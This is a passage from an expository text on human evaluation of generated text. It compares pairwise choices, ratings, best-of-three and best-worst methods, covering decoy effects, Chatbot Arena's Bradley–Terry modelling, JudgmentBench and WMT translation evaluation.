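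The clinicians rarely chose an answer that they had scored as more harmful (4% of comparisons) or less accurate (2%). They gave both answers the same harm score in another 42% of comparisons and the same accuracy score in another 37%, so something else must have decided those choices. The winning answers tended to be longer. Together, length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call all three surface features, which seems too harsh for clarity and completeness, since an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous. The results suggest that clinicians' preferences seldom contradict their views on safety but often don't reflect them.

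A text can also win a comparison without being acceptable. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question, and neither text contained a blank. Two of three annotators chose the second text, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Other annotators, who rated each text on its own from 1 to 7, gave the first a 4 and the second a 2 because the second broke more of the instructions.

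A "both bad" option, separate from the one for ties, would record such cases. An "equally good/bad" option doesn't, because it gives a pair of excellent texts the same label as a pair of useless ones. But a "both bad" option wouldn't reveal X's failures, since Y's text is acceptable every time X's is terrible.

Asking how strongly annotators prefer the winner would reveal X's heavy defeats. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2, X gains 0.6 points per prompt from its narrow wins and loses 0.8 from its heavy defeats. This puts Y 0.2 ahead, the same as the difference between their mean ratings. Like a mean rating, this calculation assumes that the steps between labels are equal and that annotators switch from one label to the next at the same point.

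A separate yes/no check of each text for disqualifying errors needs neither assumption. For the bridge article, a checker would mark summary C for its wrong closing date whether or not that summary won, and the researchers could report each system's rate of such errors alongside its win rate.

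## What changes when annotators choose among three texts instead of two?

A third text can change which of the other two wins, even if no annotator changes her preference between them. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a concise style and 40% a detailed one. If they see one text in each style, the concise text wins 60 to 40. A researcher then adds a second concise text almost identical to the first, perhaps from a newer version of the same system. The annotators who prefer concise texts split evenly between the two, so each gets 30% of the votes and the detailed text wins with 40%.

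| Text | Share among two | Share among three, by Luce's axiom | Actual share among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concise text | 60% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Second concise text | | 37.5% | 30% |
| Detailed text | 40% | 25% | 40% |

The detailed text wins the three-way comparison with 40% of the votes, because the two concise texts split the votes of the 60% of annotators who would choose either one over it. This result violates Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds between two texts don't depend on what else is on offer. Under the axiom, the three texts would have strengths of 3, 3 and 2, and the detailed text would get only 2/8 of the votes. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, to which he added a second recording of the same symphony.

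Luce's axiom can hold for every annotator and still fail for the group. An annotator who likes concise texts never picks the detailed one, whether she sees two texts or three. The odds change only when a researcher combines votes from people with different tastes. If 40% of annotators pick the detailed text and 30% pick each of two concise ones, Luce's formula predicts that the detailed text would beat either concise text 57% of the time in a pairwise comparison. It would actually win 40% of the time, because everyone who likes concise texts would vote against it.

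Vote splitting can't explain a text's win when more than half of the annotators choose it, because they would still choose it if one of the other two texts were removed. So it probably doesn't explain GPT-3's success in Goyal and colleagues' study, where a majority of annotators picked GPT-3 as best on more than half of the articles.

### When a worse option helps its neighbour

Vote splitting hurts the text that the newcomer resembles. An inferior newcomer can instead help the option it resembles, as Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. For example, one beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers could then add a decoy beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy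 is clearly worse than the first beer, but not clearly worse than the second, because it is cheaper than the second.

Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points, although students chose the decoy itself only 2% of the time. This is called the attraction effect, or decoy effect. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. The effect violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Regularity is a weaker rule than Luce's axiom. Without it, a text that annotators choose more than half the time among three could still lose to one of the others in a pair.

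Huber and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may simplify a hard choice by settling on the option that plainly beats another. The decoy also widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the first beer's 20-point disadvantage seem smaller. For the bridge article, an annotator may struggle to choose between summary B, which is accurate but clumsy, and summary C, which reads well but has the wrong closing date. If she also sees a summary that is accurate but even clumsier than B, she may settle on B because it is plainly better than that one.

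The closest test with texts comes from research on search engines. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had crowd workers rank three documents by their relevance to a topic. One was relevant, one was irrelevant, and the third was either a decoy, similar to the irrelevant document but a worse match for the topic, or a document unlike the other two. Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 35% of the time when the third document was a decoy, and 12% of the time when it was not. If the decoy had split votes with the irrelevant document, it would have lowered that document's share.

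That effect is large, but it may not be the one Huber and colleagues found. A computer program scored the decoy as the worse match, and workers may not have noticed that it was worse. Eickhoff also had no condition with only two documents, so the result doesn't show that the decoy violated regularity. Perhaps workers who didn't understand a topic took two similar documents as a hint about what it meant. Similarly, if two of three generated summaries give the same wrong closing date, an annotator who doesn't check the article may trust the date because the two summaries agree.

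In a larger experiment, labels from the decoy task matched expert labels 71% of the time, compared with 79% for labels from workers who judged one document at a time. When Eickhoff used the labels to rank search systems, the decoy labels produced rankings further from the experts' in all eight sets of systems. The two tasks also differed in format, so some of the difference in results may come from turning a ranking into yes/no labels.

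### Failures to find the attraction effect

The attraction effect seems to depend heavily on describing options with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or read about at least one property of the options instead of being given a number for it. None produced an attraction effect, and in some the decoy seemed to hurt the option it resembled. When people could also choose a diluted grape drink, the share choosing the normal one fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

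Researchers also varied how the same options were presented. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. When the chance of winning was shown as a number, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28% in one experiment and from 21% to 37% in another. When the chance was shown as the shaded part of a wheel, the share hardly changed (24% to 26% and 34% to 35%).

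In another test, more relevant to generated text, Frederick and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had found an attraction effect when people saw each product's quality as both a number and a verbal description. They reproduced the effect with the original materials, but it disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the descriptions.

Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replies that such failures are no surprise, because a decoy can't do much if people care much more about something else or don't notice that one option is worse in every respect. But Rath and colleagues (2025) report that a later study by Trendl and colleagues, which used films and met the conditions set by the effect's defenders, still found an effect of zero. Rath and colleagues suspect that many failed experiments didn't meet the requirement that the decoy be truly inferior to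 exactly one option.

An inferior third option can also make people less likely to choose the option it resembles. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) report this effect in a controlled experiment where 55 people chose between lotteries whose prizes appeared as coloured bars. The effect was weaker when people compared the lotteries one property at a time. Annotators judging overall quality probably compare whole texts more often than single properties, so adding an inferior third text might hurt the chances of the text it resembles as easily as help them.

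Given these results, the classic attraction effect is unlikely to affect most best-of-three choices between texts, because texts have no visible scores and one is rarely worse than another in every respect. Eickhoff's result is still a reason for caution when annotators have to find the right answer but don't know enough to do so.

### Near-copies on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena see only two answers at a time, so they can't split their votes between near-copies. But near-copies can still cause errors in the Bradley–Terry model, which infers a pair's odds partly from each system's results against others. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested these inferences on 1.8 million votes and found that they fail for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B's results against other models imply that it should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3%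 of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them.

Two nearly identical versions of a model share most of their strengths and weaknesses. A prompt that suits one usually suits the other, and a voter who dislikes the style of one will dislike the other's. These influences cancel out in a direct comparison, so the vote depends on the few details in which the two answers differ. A small but consistent advantage therefore wins more often than it would against an unrelated model, where taste and luck matter more.

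Bakshi and colleagues measured this by adding a multiplier *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that *i* beats *j* = *k* × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

*k* is 1 for unrelated models. A *k* of 1.37 means that votes are as one-sided as the ordinary model would predict if the gap in scores were 37% larger.

| Relation between the models | Pairs in the 2023–24 votes | *k*, 2023–24 votes | Actual win rate where Bradley–Terry predicts 60% | *k*, 2025 votes |
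|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 63.5% | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 62.5% | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 61.2% | 1.17 |

The 2025 figures come from far fewer votes. Together they differ clearly from 1, but they are too imprecise to show that closer relatives have larger multipliers. Launch timing doesn't seem to be the cause, since unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a *k* of 0.99.

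The size of the effect depends on how researchers treat ties, which the table leaves out. Voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and 35% of those between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the three multipliers for 2023–24 to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Voters apparently either call near-copies a tie or clearly prefer one.

Similar wording and formatting predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did. Similar wording explained almost all of the effect of family relations in the 2025 votes, but not in the earlier votes. It may make differences easier to spot, or it may just be a sign that two models share other traits.

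The effect hardly matters for the overall leaderboard. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so correcting for related models moves the average model by only 2.2 points on the Arena scale and the most affected model by 8. The effect matters more when a company wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

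Bakshi and colleagues also tried to correct the scores, which put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Their correction, which added a few parameters, roughly halved this error on votes not used to fit it. Most of the overall improvement came from predicting ties better. When they applied the same correction, unchanged, to newer models, the gain in predicting winners was too small for their test to confirm.

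### The same question with three answers

To test vote splitting itself, Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges so they could control which answers appeared together. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, 138,400 times in all. In the central comparison, a judge saw answers from two unrelated models, plus a third answer from either a near relative of the first model or another unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the third answer shouldn't affect the odds between the other two.

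When the third answer came from a model related to one of the other two, the odds between those two moved towards the unrelated model for all four judges. The average shift in log-odds was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so the third model took its votes mostly from the model it was related to.

The shift is far smaller than in the example with two concise texts, where the odds of the detailed text against the first concise one doubled from 2:3 to 4:3, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds. A shift of 0.10 would raise the detailed text's share from the 25% that Luce's axiom predicts to about 27%, and it would still lose. Two models from one family write different answers, so their votes split only partly.

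This shift also comes from adding up choices across prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within each prompt, the average fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12, while the estimates for the other two were slightly negative and consistent with no shift. Prompts can split votes just as annotators do. Suppose two systems write concise answers and a third writes detailed ones, and everyone agrees that a concise answer is best on 60% of prompts and a detailed one on the rest. The concise systems then win 30% each and the detailed system wins 40%, although no single choice breaks Luce's axiom. The shift matters to a researcher who reports total shares, whatever its source, but it doesn't mean that judges choose inconsistently.

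The experiment provides little evidence of how strongly people would react. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Instructed to Bias* that decoys shifted older language models' choices in different directions. When products were described by price and quality, a decoy meant to favour the expensive option raised that option's share by 24 points for one model and lowered it by 18 points for another. If models differ this much, researchers can't assume that people will behave like any of them.

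The best human evidence in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* comes from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,396 people saw up to four short answers on one screen and rated each on a slider. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. The shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). It was 0.17 over both pairs of versions, with an interval that included zero, and close to zero for different sizes of a model. People's ratings of related answers rose and fell together more than their ratings of unrelated ones, which is the condition for vote splitting. But because people rated the answers instead of picking a winner, the size of the effect in a real best-of-three choice is still unknown.

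### Reading and ordering three texts

Two texts can appear in two orders, but three can appear in six. With 300 articles, a researcher can show each order of a pair 150 times but each order of three only 50 times. Using only three rotating orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), as Bakshi and colleagues did, puts every text in each position equally often. But B then directly follows A in two of the three orders, while A never directly follows B. If a text looks worse straight after an excellent one, this favours A over B.

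A longer list may also strengthen position bias. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* that people choosing the best answer strongly favoured answers near the top of the list, and more so when they had more answers to process. Even when the order is balanced, position bias makes the gaps between systems look too small, as it does with pairs. If position decides 20% of choices, a system that would get 50% of the votes on quality alone gets 47%, and one that would get 17% gets 20%.

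Choosing among three texts can require less reading overall than comparing pairs when the source is long. Suppose a researcher needs 295 pairwise comparisons or 235 best-of-three choices to separate systems with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and each task includes a 600-word article and 60-word summaries. Annotators then read about 212,000 words for the pairs and 183,000 for the threes, because each reading of an article yields more results when they choose among three summaries. Best-of-three choices require more reading than pairs if the article is less than about twice as long as a summary, or if there is no source to read, as with stories.

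These figures are based on the assumption that annotators read three texts as carefully as two. That seems doubtful for long stories, since an annotator who has finished the third may remember little of the first.

### When three is a sound choice

Comparing three texts at once works well when the texts are short, the source is long, and the systems are clearly different. It also suits a product that shows users three suggestions, because the researcher then wants to know which one people pick, including any effect of vote splitting. It is a poor way to compare two versions of one system with a rival. Researchers can instead compare the two versions directly, then compare only the better one with the rival.

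If near-copies must appear together, asking annotators for the worst text as well as the best greatly reduces the risk. In the example with two concise texts, the 60% of annotators who prefer concise writing would all choose the detailed text as the worst, while the other 40% would split their worst votes between the two concise texts.

| Text | Best | Worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
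| First concise text | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Second concise text | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Detailed text | 40% | 60% | −20 |

The detailed text now comes last. The researcher can also recover the 60 to 40 result between either concise text and the detailed one from the two answers.

Researchers can also show some of the texts in pairs to other annotators and compare the odds with those from the three-way choices. In the concise and detailed example, researchers would expect from the three-way votes that the detailed text would win 57% of pairs, and about 65 pairwise votes would usually be enough to show that this is wrong. Detecting a shift as small as the one among the model judges would take more than 3,000 votes, but a shift that small would rarely change the winner. Pairwise checks can also reveal a decoy's influence, which a best-and-worst question can't do because annotators still see the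 decoy when they answer it.

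## Which method is more reliable when both are tried on the same texts?

If comparison cancels out differences between annotators' standards, annotators should agree more when they compare texts than when they rate them. In most direct tests they do, but the gain is often small, and for some criteria ratings produce more agreement. Few of these tests check whether the annotators were right, because researchers would need texts whose order of quality they already know, not just a second set of judgments.

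### Early tests of agreement

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one group of annotators rated texts one at a time, and another compared two texts on the same criteria, using a slider to show which they preferred and how strongly. The texts were weather forecasts for companies with offshore oil rigs, short descriptions meant to pick out one picture from a group, and introductions to Wikipedia articles in which systems had chosen how to refer to people. The table gives agreement as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1.

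| Texts | Judgments: ratings, comparisons | Criterion | Agreement: ratings, comparisons | Significant differences between systems: ratings, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 300, 300 | Clarity | 0.54, 0.72 | 19, 26 (of 45) |
| Wikipedia | 300, 300 | Fluency | 0.76, 0.73 | 27, 24 (of 45) |
| Forecasts | 484, 1,210 | Clarity | 0.50, 0.63 | 24, 34 (of 55) |
| Forecasts | 484, 1,210 | Readability | 0.53, 0.54 | 23, 32 (of 55) |
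| Pictures | 896, 3,136 | Clarity | 0.47, 0.57 | 7, 19 (of 28) |
| Pictures | 896, 3,136 | Fluency | 0.68, 0.65 | 15, 22 (of 28) |

Comparison improved agreement on clarity in all three experiments, while agreement on fluency hardly changed. But two of the three comparison experiments collected far more judgments, which makes significant differences easier to find and probably raises agreement. In the forecast experiments, each annotator gave two ratings per system but saw each system's texts in ten comparisons, so the ranking from her comparisons was less noisy.

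Kendall's W also tends to be lower with more annotators, even if any two of them agree equally well. Eight people rated the picture descriptions and 28 compared them. Converting W for fluency to the average correlation between two annotators' rankings gives about 0.63 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons, so the small fall in the table disappears.

The Wikipedia experiments are the fairest test, with ten annotators and 300 judgments for each method. Annotators agreed better with their own earlier judgments of clarity when they compared texts than when they rated them (0.69 against 0.53), but not with their judgments of fluency (0.71 against 0.72). Belz and Kow conclude that annotators found clarity hard to judge from one text at a time. This is plausible, but the comparison also gave annotators extra help, because the second text was always the original article and the page highlighted the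 references that differed. An annotator who wasn't sure whom a name or pronoun referred to could look at the original. The gain in agreement may therefore come partly from having a good text to check against, which researchers could also show to annotators who rate.

### Equal numbers of judgments

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale, keeping the number of judgments at about 64,000 for each method. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the ratings, twenty workers scored each term. For best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative.

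Split-half reliability (the correlation between scores from two random halves of the judgments) was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer judgments. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgments as ratings did to reach 0.95.

A best-worst judgment takes more work than a rating, because the worker reads four terms and gives two answers. To reach a reliability of 0.95, workers gave about 19,000 answers for best-worst scaling and 32,000 for ratings, but they read about 38,000 terms for best-worst scaling and 32,000 for ratings. The extra reading is trivial when the items are single words, but with news summaries it could offset most of the work saved by giving fewer answers.

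The advantage of best-worst scaling was largest for terms that were hard to rate. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, so small inconsistencies in the ratings could easily change their order. When workers rated the same term again, a few minutes to a few days later, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points.

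Kiritchenko and Mohammad argue that reproducible scores are likely to be true. But if most workers misread a phrase in the same way, both halves of the judgments will give it the same wrong score.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that the better method can depend on the criterion. Crowd workers judged five summaries of each of 100 news articles, four by systems and one reference summary. For both coherence and repetition, one group of 60 workers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and another group of 60 ranked the five from best to worst without ties.

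| Criterion and method | Agreement on individual summaries (Krippendorff's alpha) | Split-half reliability of the systems' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking almost doubled agreement on coherence but lowered it on repetition. Most summaries contained no repetition, so workers who rated them could give them all a 7. Workers who ranked them had to put equally good summaries in some order, and different workers chose different orders. Several workers complained about having to rank equally good summaries.

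The two columns of figures also differ greatly. Workers often disagreed about a particular summary, yet two independent halves of the study gave the systems nearly the same scores, because averaging removed most of the noise. High correlations are also fairly easy to get with only five systems, some of them far apart. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order for repetition, and for coherence they disagreed only about two systems whose scores didn't differ significantly.

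For a researcher who only wants to compare systems, the choice between ratings and comparisons may matter less than how the judgments are spread across texts. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that one judgment on each of many summaries gave more reliable system scores than several judgments on each of fewer summaries at the same cost. The usual practice of collecting several judgments per summary lets researchers measure agreement but makes the comparison of systems less precise.

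### Faster answers, but more of them

A comparison usually takes less time than a rating, but a study may need many more comparisons. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) tried six methods at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. Two, interviews and written comments, don't produce a ranking. The other four were five-point ratings, yes/no judgments, pairwise comparison, and picking the best and worst of four texts. Five people used each method, and they all judged the same eight answers to one question about an internal web page. These were the best and worst of 20 answers from each of four models.

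| Method | Average time per person |
|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 26 minutes |
| Yes/no judgments | 33 minutes |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes |

Pairwise comparison took the longest because it required the most answers. Comparing every pair of eight texts on ten criteria takes 280 answers, while rating each text on the same criteria takes 80. Participants spent roughly 20 seconds on each rating and 13 on each comparison. Three of the five people who compared pairs called the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. The researchers could have avoided much of the time and tedium by comparing only some of the pairs.

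GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under all four methods. Pairwise comparison put Luminous Base second and Llama 2 third, and the other three methods reversed them. With five people per method, chance could easily explain that difference.

Popp and colleagues also calculated that a full study of the four models would need 32 people for five-point ratings, at a cost of €169, and 299 people for pairwise comparison, at a cost of €3,673. These projections depend on how large the differences between models are, and a sample of five people is too small to estimate those differences with any precision.

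To check correctness, Popp and colleagues measured how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference answer they had chosen. All four methods agreed well with this measure. However, the researchers had also used it to select the worst answer from each model, so any method that could tell good answers from bad ones was likely to agree with it.

Comparisons also save little time in some studies of other material. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, found them slightly faster than five-point ratings for videos of gesturing avatars, and *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in speed for image captions. Comparison improved agreement in both studies.

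### Recovering an intended order

*JudgmentBench* comes closer to measuring correctness because its researchers built an order of quality into the texts. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment with GPT-3 stories also relied on an expected order, but one based on model size. The 30 tasks in *JudgmentBench* were typical of work at large law firms, such as advising a client on a merger agreement or outlining objections to a subpoena. For each task, the researchers had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write texts at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance.

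The annotators were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On one task, a lawyer scored three texts separately, one from each level. On the next, she compared three such texts in pairs and could not declare a tie. She never used both methods on the same task. She scored each text with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, which had between 2 and 26 criteria and included deductions for faults such as invented facts.

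| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Pairs of texts in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 overstates how accurate individual lawyers were. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 choices. If every choice independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, a majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time. The majority actually matched it 93% of the time for good against intermediate texts, 83% for excellent against good, and 97% for excellent against intermediate. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 means the order was perfect on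 most tasks.

Even after pooling, the average rubric scores put two levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, which is compatible with guessing. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, a text from a higher level earned the same number of points as one from a lower level. The higher-level text earned more points in 13–14% of all cases and fewer in 11–12%. Removing the deductions hardly improved the result.

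The experiment shows that comparison beat these rubrics, but it did not test five-point ratings. A lawyer who gives one score for overall quality can reward a subtle argument that no criterion in the rubric mentions, so she might recover the intended order much better than the rubrics did. A different set of criteria might also have done better.

It also shows that agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their judgments are correct. When several lawyers used a rubric on the same text, the reliability of their scores was 0.442, which is moderate. When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because lawyers who made comparisons usually saw different texts from those levels. Still, a researcher who looked only at agreement might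 well have chosen the rubrics.

The difference between noise and bias explains this. If lawyers' choices are independent and match the intended order 66.9% of the time, two lawyers will agree in about 56% of cases, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Their disagreements therefore look like noise, which shrinks as more lawyers vote. Lawyers using a rubric all work from the same list. If that list misses what separates an excellent text from a good one, their scores share the error, and adding lawyers won't remove it.

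### How much of the advantage was length?

The text from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a judge who only counted words would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the excellent text unchanged and a new version of the weaker text. If the weaker text had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was about 400 words longer. The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

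A simple model splits the original advantage into a part *L* that reverses with length and a part *Q* that does not:

70.3% = 50% + *Q* + *L*

43.7% = 50% + *Q* − *L*

This gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*. About 66% of the advantage above chance was therefore associated with length, and an excellent text would win about 57% of comparisons with a weaker text of equal length. The 66% estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 43% to 94%. The model also assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it.

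Some of the 13.3 points may reflect more useful analysis in the longer version of the weaker text rather than bias. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the text from the higher level about as often when the difference in length was smallest (64%) as when it was largest (66%), so they didn't simply reward extra words.

A win rate of 57% is not much higher than the rubrics' 54.2%. The researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores for length, and a longer text has more chances to earn points, so the two figures don't measure the gap fairly. But the advantage of comparison could be much smaller among texts of equal length. Differences in length may also explain some of the time saved, since noticing that one memo is more thorough is quicker than checking whether its extra paragraphs are right.

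Another reason for caution about the intended order is that lawyers with at least 20 years of practice matched it in 56% of comparisons, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or fewer. The more experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length, and may also have disagreed with the model about what makes legal work excellent. *JudgmentBench* measures how well annotators recover the quality a model was told to produce, which may differ from what a good lawyer would want.

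### Properties that a text has or lacks

Comparison works poorly when most texts fully meet the criterion, as most of the summaries in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* did for repetition. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) met the same problem with dialogue in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to script conversations about everyday matters like choosing a car or fixing a printer. Language models then wrote possible replies, and annotators judged whether each one was a reasonable way to continue.

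In a pilot, the researchers also asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank replies that both made sense. The researchers concluded that people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, and that forcing a choice between two reasonable replies adds noise and lowers agreement. In the main study, five annotators answered yes or no for each reply.

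A pilot is weaker evidence than a full experiment, but the explanation fits the results for repetition. If 90% of each system's replies are reasonable, about 81% of pairs will contain two reasonable replies. In those pairs, annotators have to choose based on some other quality, such as friendliness or length, a problem that a yes/no question avoids.

A yes/no question is a poor choice when differences of degree matter. Two of the five people who made yes/no judgments for Popp and colleagues wanted options such as "partly true". Few summaries were perfectly coherent, and ranking captured differences in coherence that a yes/no question would have hidden.

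### Translation's changes of method

Machine translation researchers have changed their method of human evaluation several times, and not always towards comparison. Most of the changes took place at WMT, an annual conference where systems compete to translate the same texts. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) outline the history in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. In 2006, annotators rated fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) on five-point scales. In 2007, the organisers began asking them to rank five translations of the same sentence, because this improved agreement.

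WMT used ranking for about a decade, tried ratings from 0 to 100 in 2016, and replaced ranking with these ratings in the main evaluation in 2017. Ratings suit a large competition better in some ways. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, whereas the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of systems. A rating also indicates how good a translation is, which a ranking doesn't. According to Song and colleagues, the 0–100 ratings were reliable with 15 or more judgments per item.

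The 0–100 ratings were less reliable as a measure of translation quality. As systems improved, the ratings sometimes placed excellent human translations below machine output. In 2021, WMT therefore introduced a method in which professional translators mark each error, name its type and rate its severity, and a formula converts the errors into a score. The method also puts more emphasis on showing annotators the surrounding text. Since the annotators and the context changed along with the task, this history doesn't show that the 0–100 scale itself was at fault.

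Song and colleagues then tested whether showing two translations together would improve on this method. Professional translators judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better without marking errors. The last task had five options, ranging from the first translation being "much better" to the second being "much better". The same three translators judged each text in all three ways.

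| | Marking errors, one text at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Time per translation | | about 20% more | about 60% less |

To compare agreement, the researchers reduced every judgment to a win, loss or tie. Simply choosing the better translation produced only slightly more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time, but it was much faster. Marking errors side by side produced the most agreement, probably because translators treated the two translations more consistently. When both translations of a Chinese text contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. For German, the share rose from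 45% to 79%.

All three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs that the researchers tested. In the tenth, both kinds of error marking found a significant difference, while the direct choices slightly favoured the other system. Translators who chose directly also declared more ties, so direct choice may miss small differences.

The study measured agreement and consistency more than correctness, which it checked only partially. The researchers reviewed 50 passages translated from Chinese and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked when they saw texts side by side but not when they saw one at a time. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since the translators marked single texts in 2023 and side-by-side texts in 2024.

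WMT's newer method, error span annotation, brings back the 0–100 score. Annotators mark errors without naming their type, then use the marks as guidance to score the translation (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). When WMT used this method in 2026, annotators marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items from 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026).

The latest version, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), combines absolute scores with comparison. Annotators see several translations of the same document together, mark errors, and give each translation its own score from 0% to 100%. In a test with 12 models translating from English into Japanese, this was faster and less noisy than judging one translation at a time. Annotators can use the other translations to keep their standards consistent, and researchers still learn how good each translation is. WMT seems to have moved in this direction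 too, since *Pearmut* (2026) lists the findings of the 2026 competition under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

The choice of annotators may matter more than any of these changes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had more highly qualified annotators use error span annotation in nearly the same set-up as WMT. They spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators, and marked 3.34 errors instead of 0.65. Some of the extra marks may be mistaken or matters of taste. But 34 seconds leaves little time to read a passage and its translation closely, and an annotator who misses an error can't take it into account in either a rating or a comparison.

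## What does Chatbot Arena gain from blind votes by the public?

A visitor to Chatbot Arena can type any prompt, such as a request to summarise the article about the bridge. Two anonymous models answer side by side. If neither answer seems clearly better, she can continue the conversation with both. She then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows her which models she was comparing only after she votes.

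In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many users to follow one set of grading rules. But a vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, since the voter has to decide whether either answer is good enough.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across the site, where users now also compare images, videos and code. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

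### What a lead in points means

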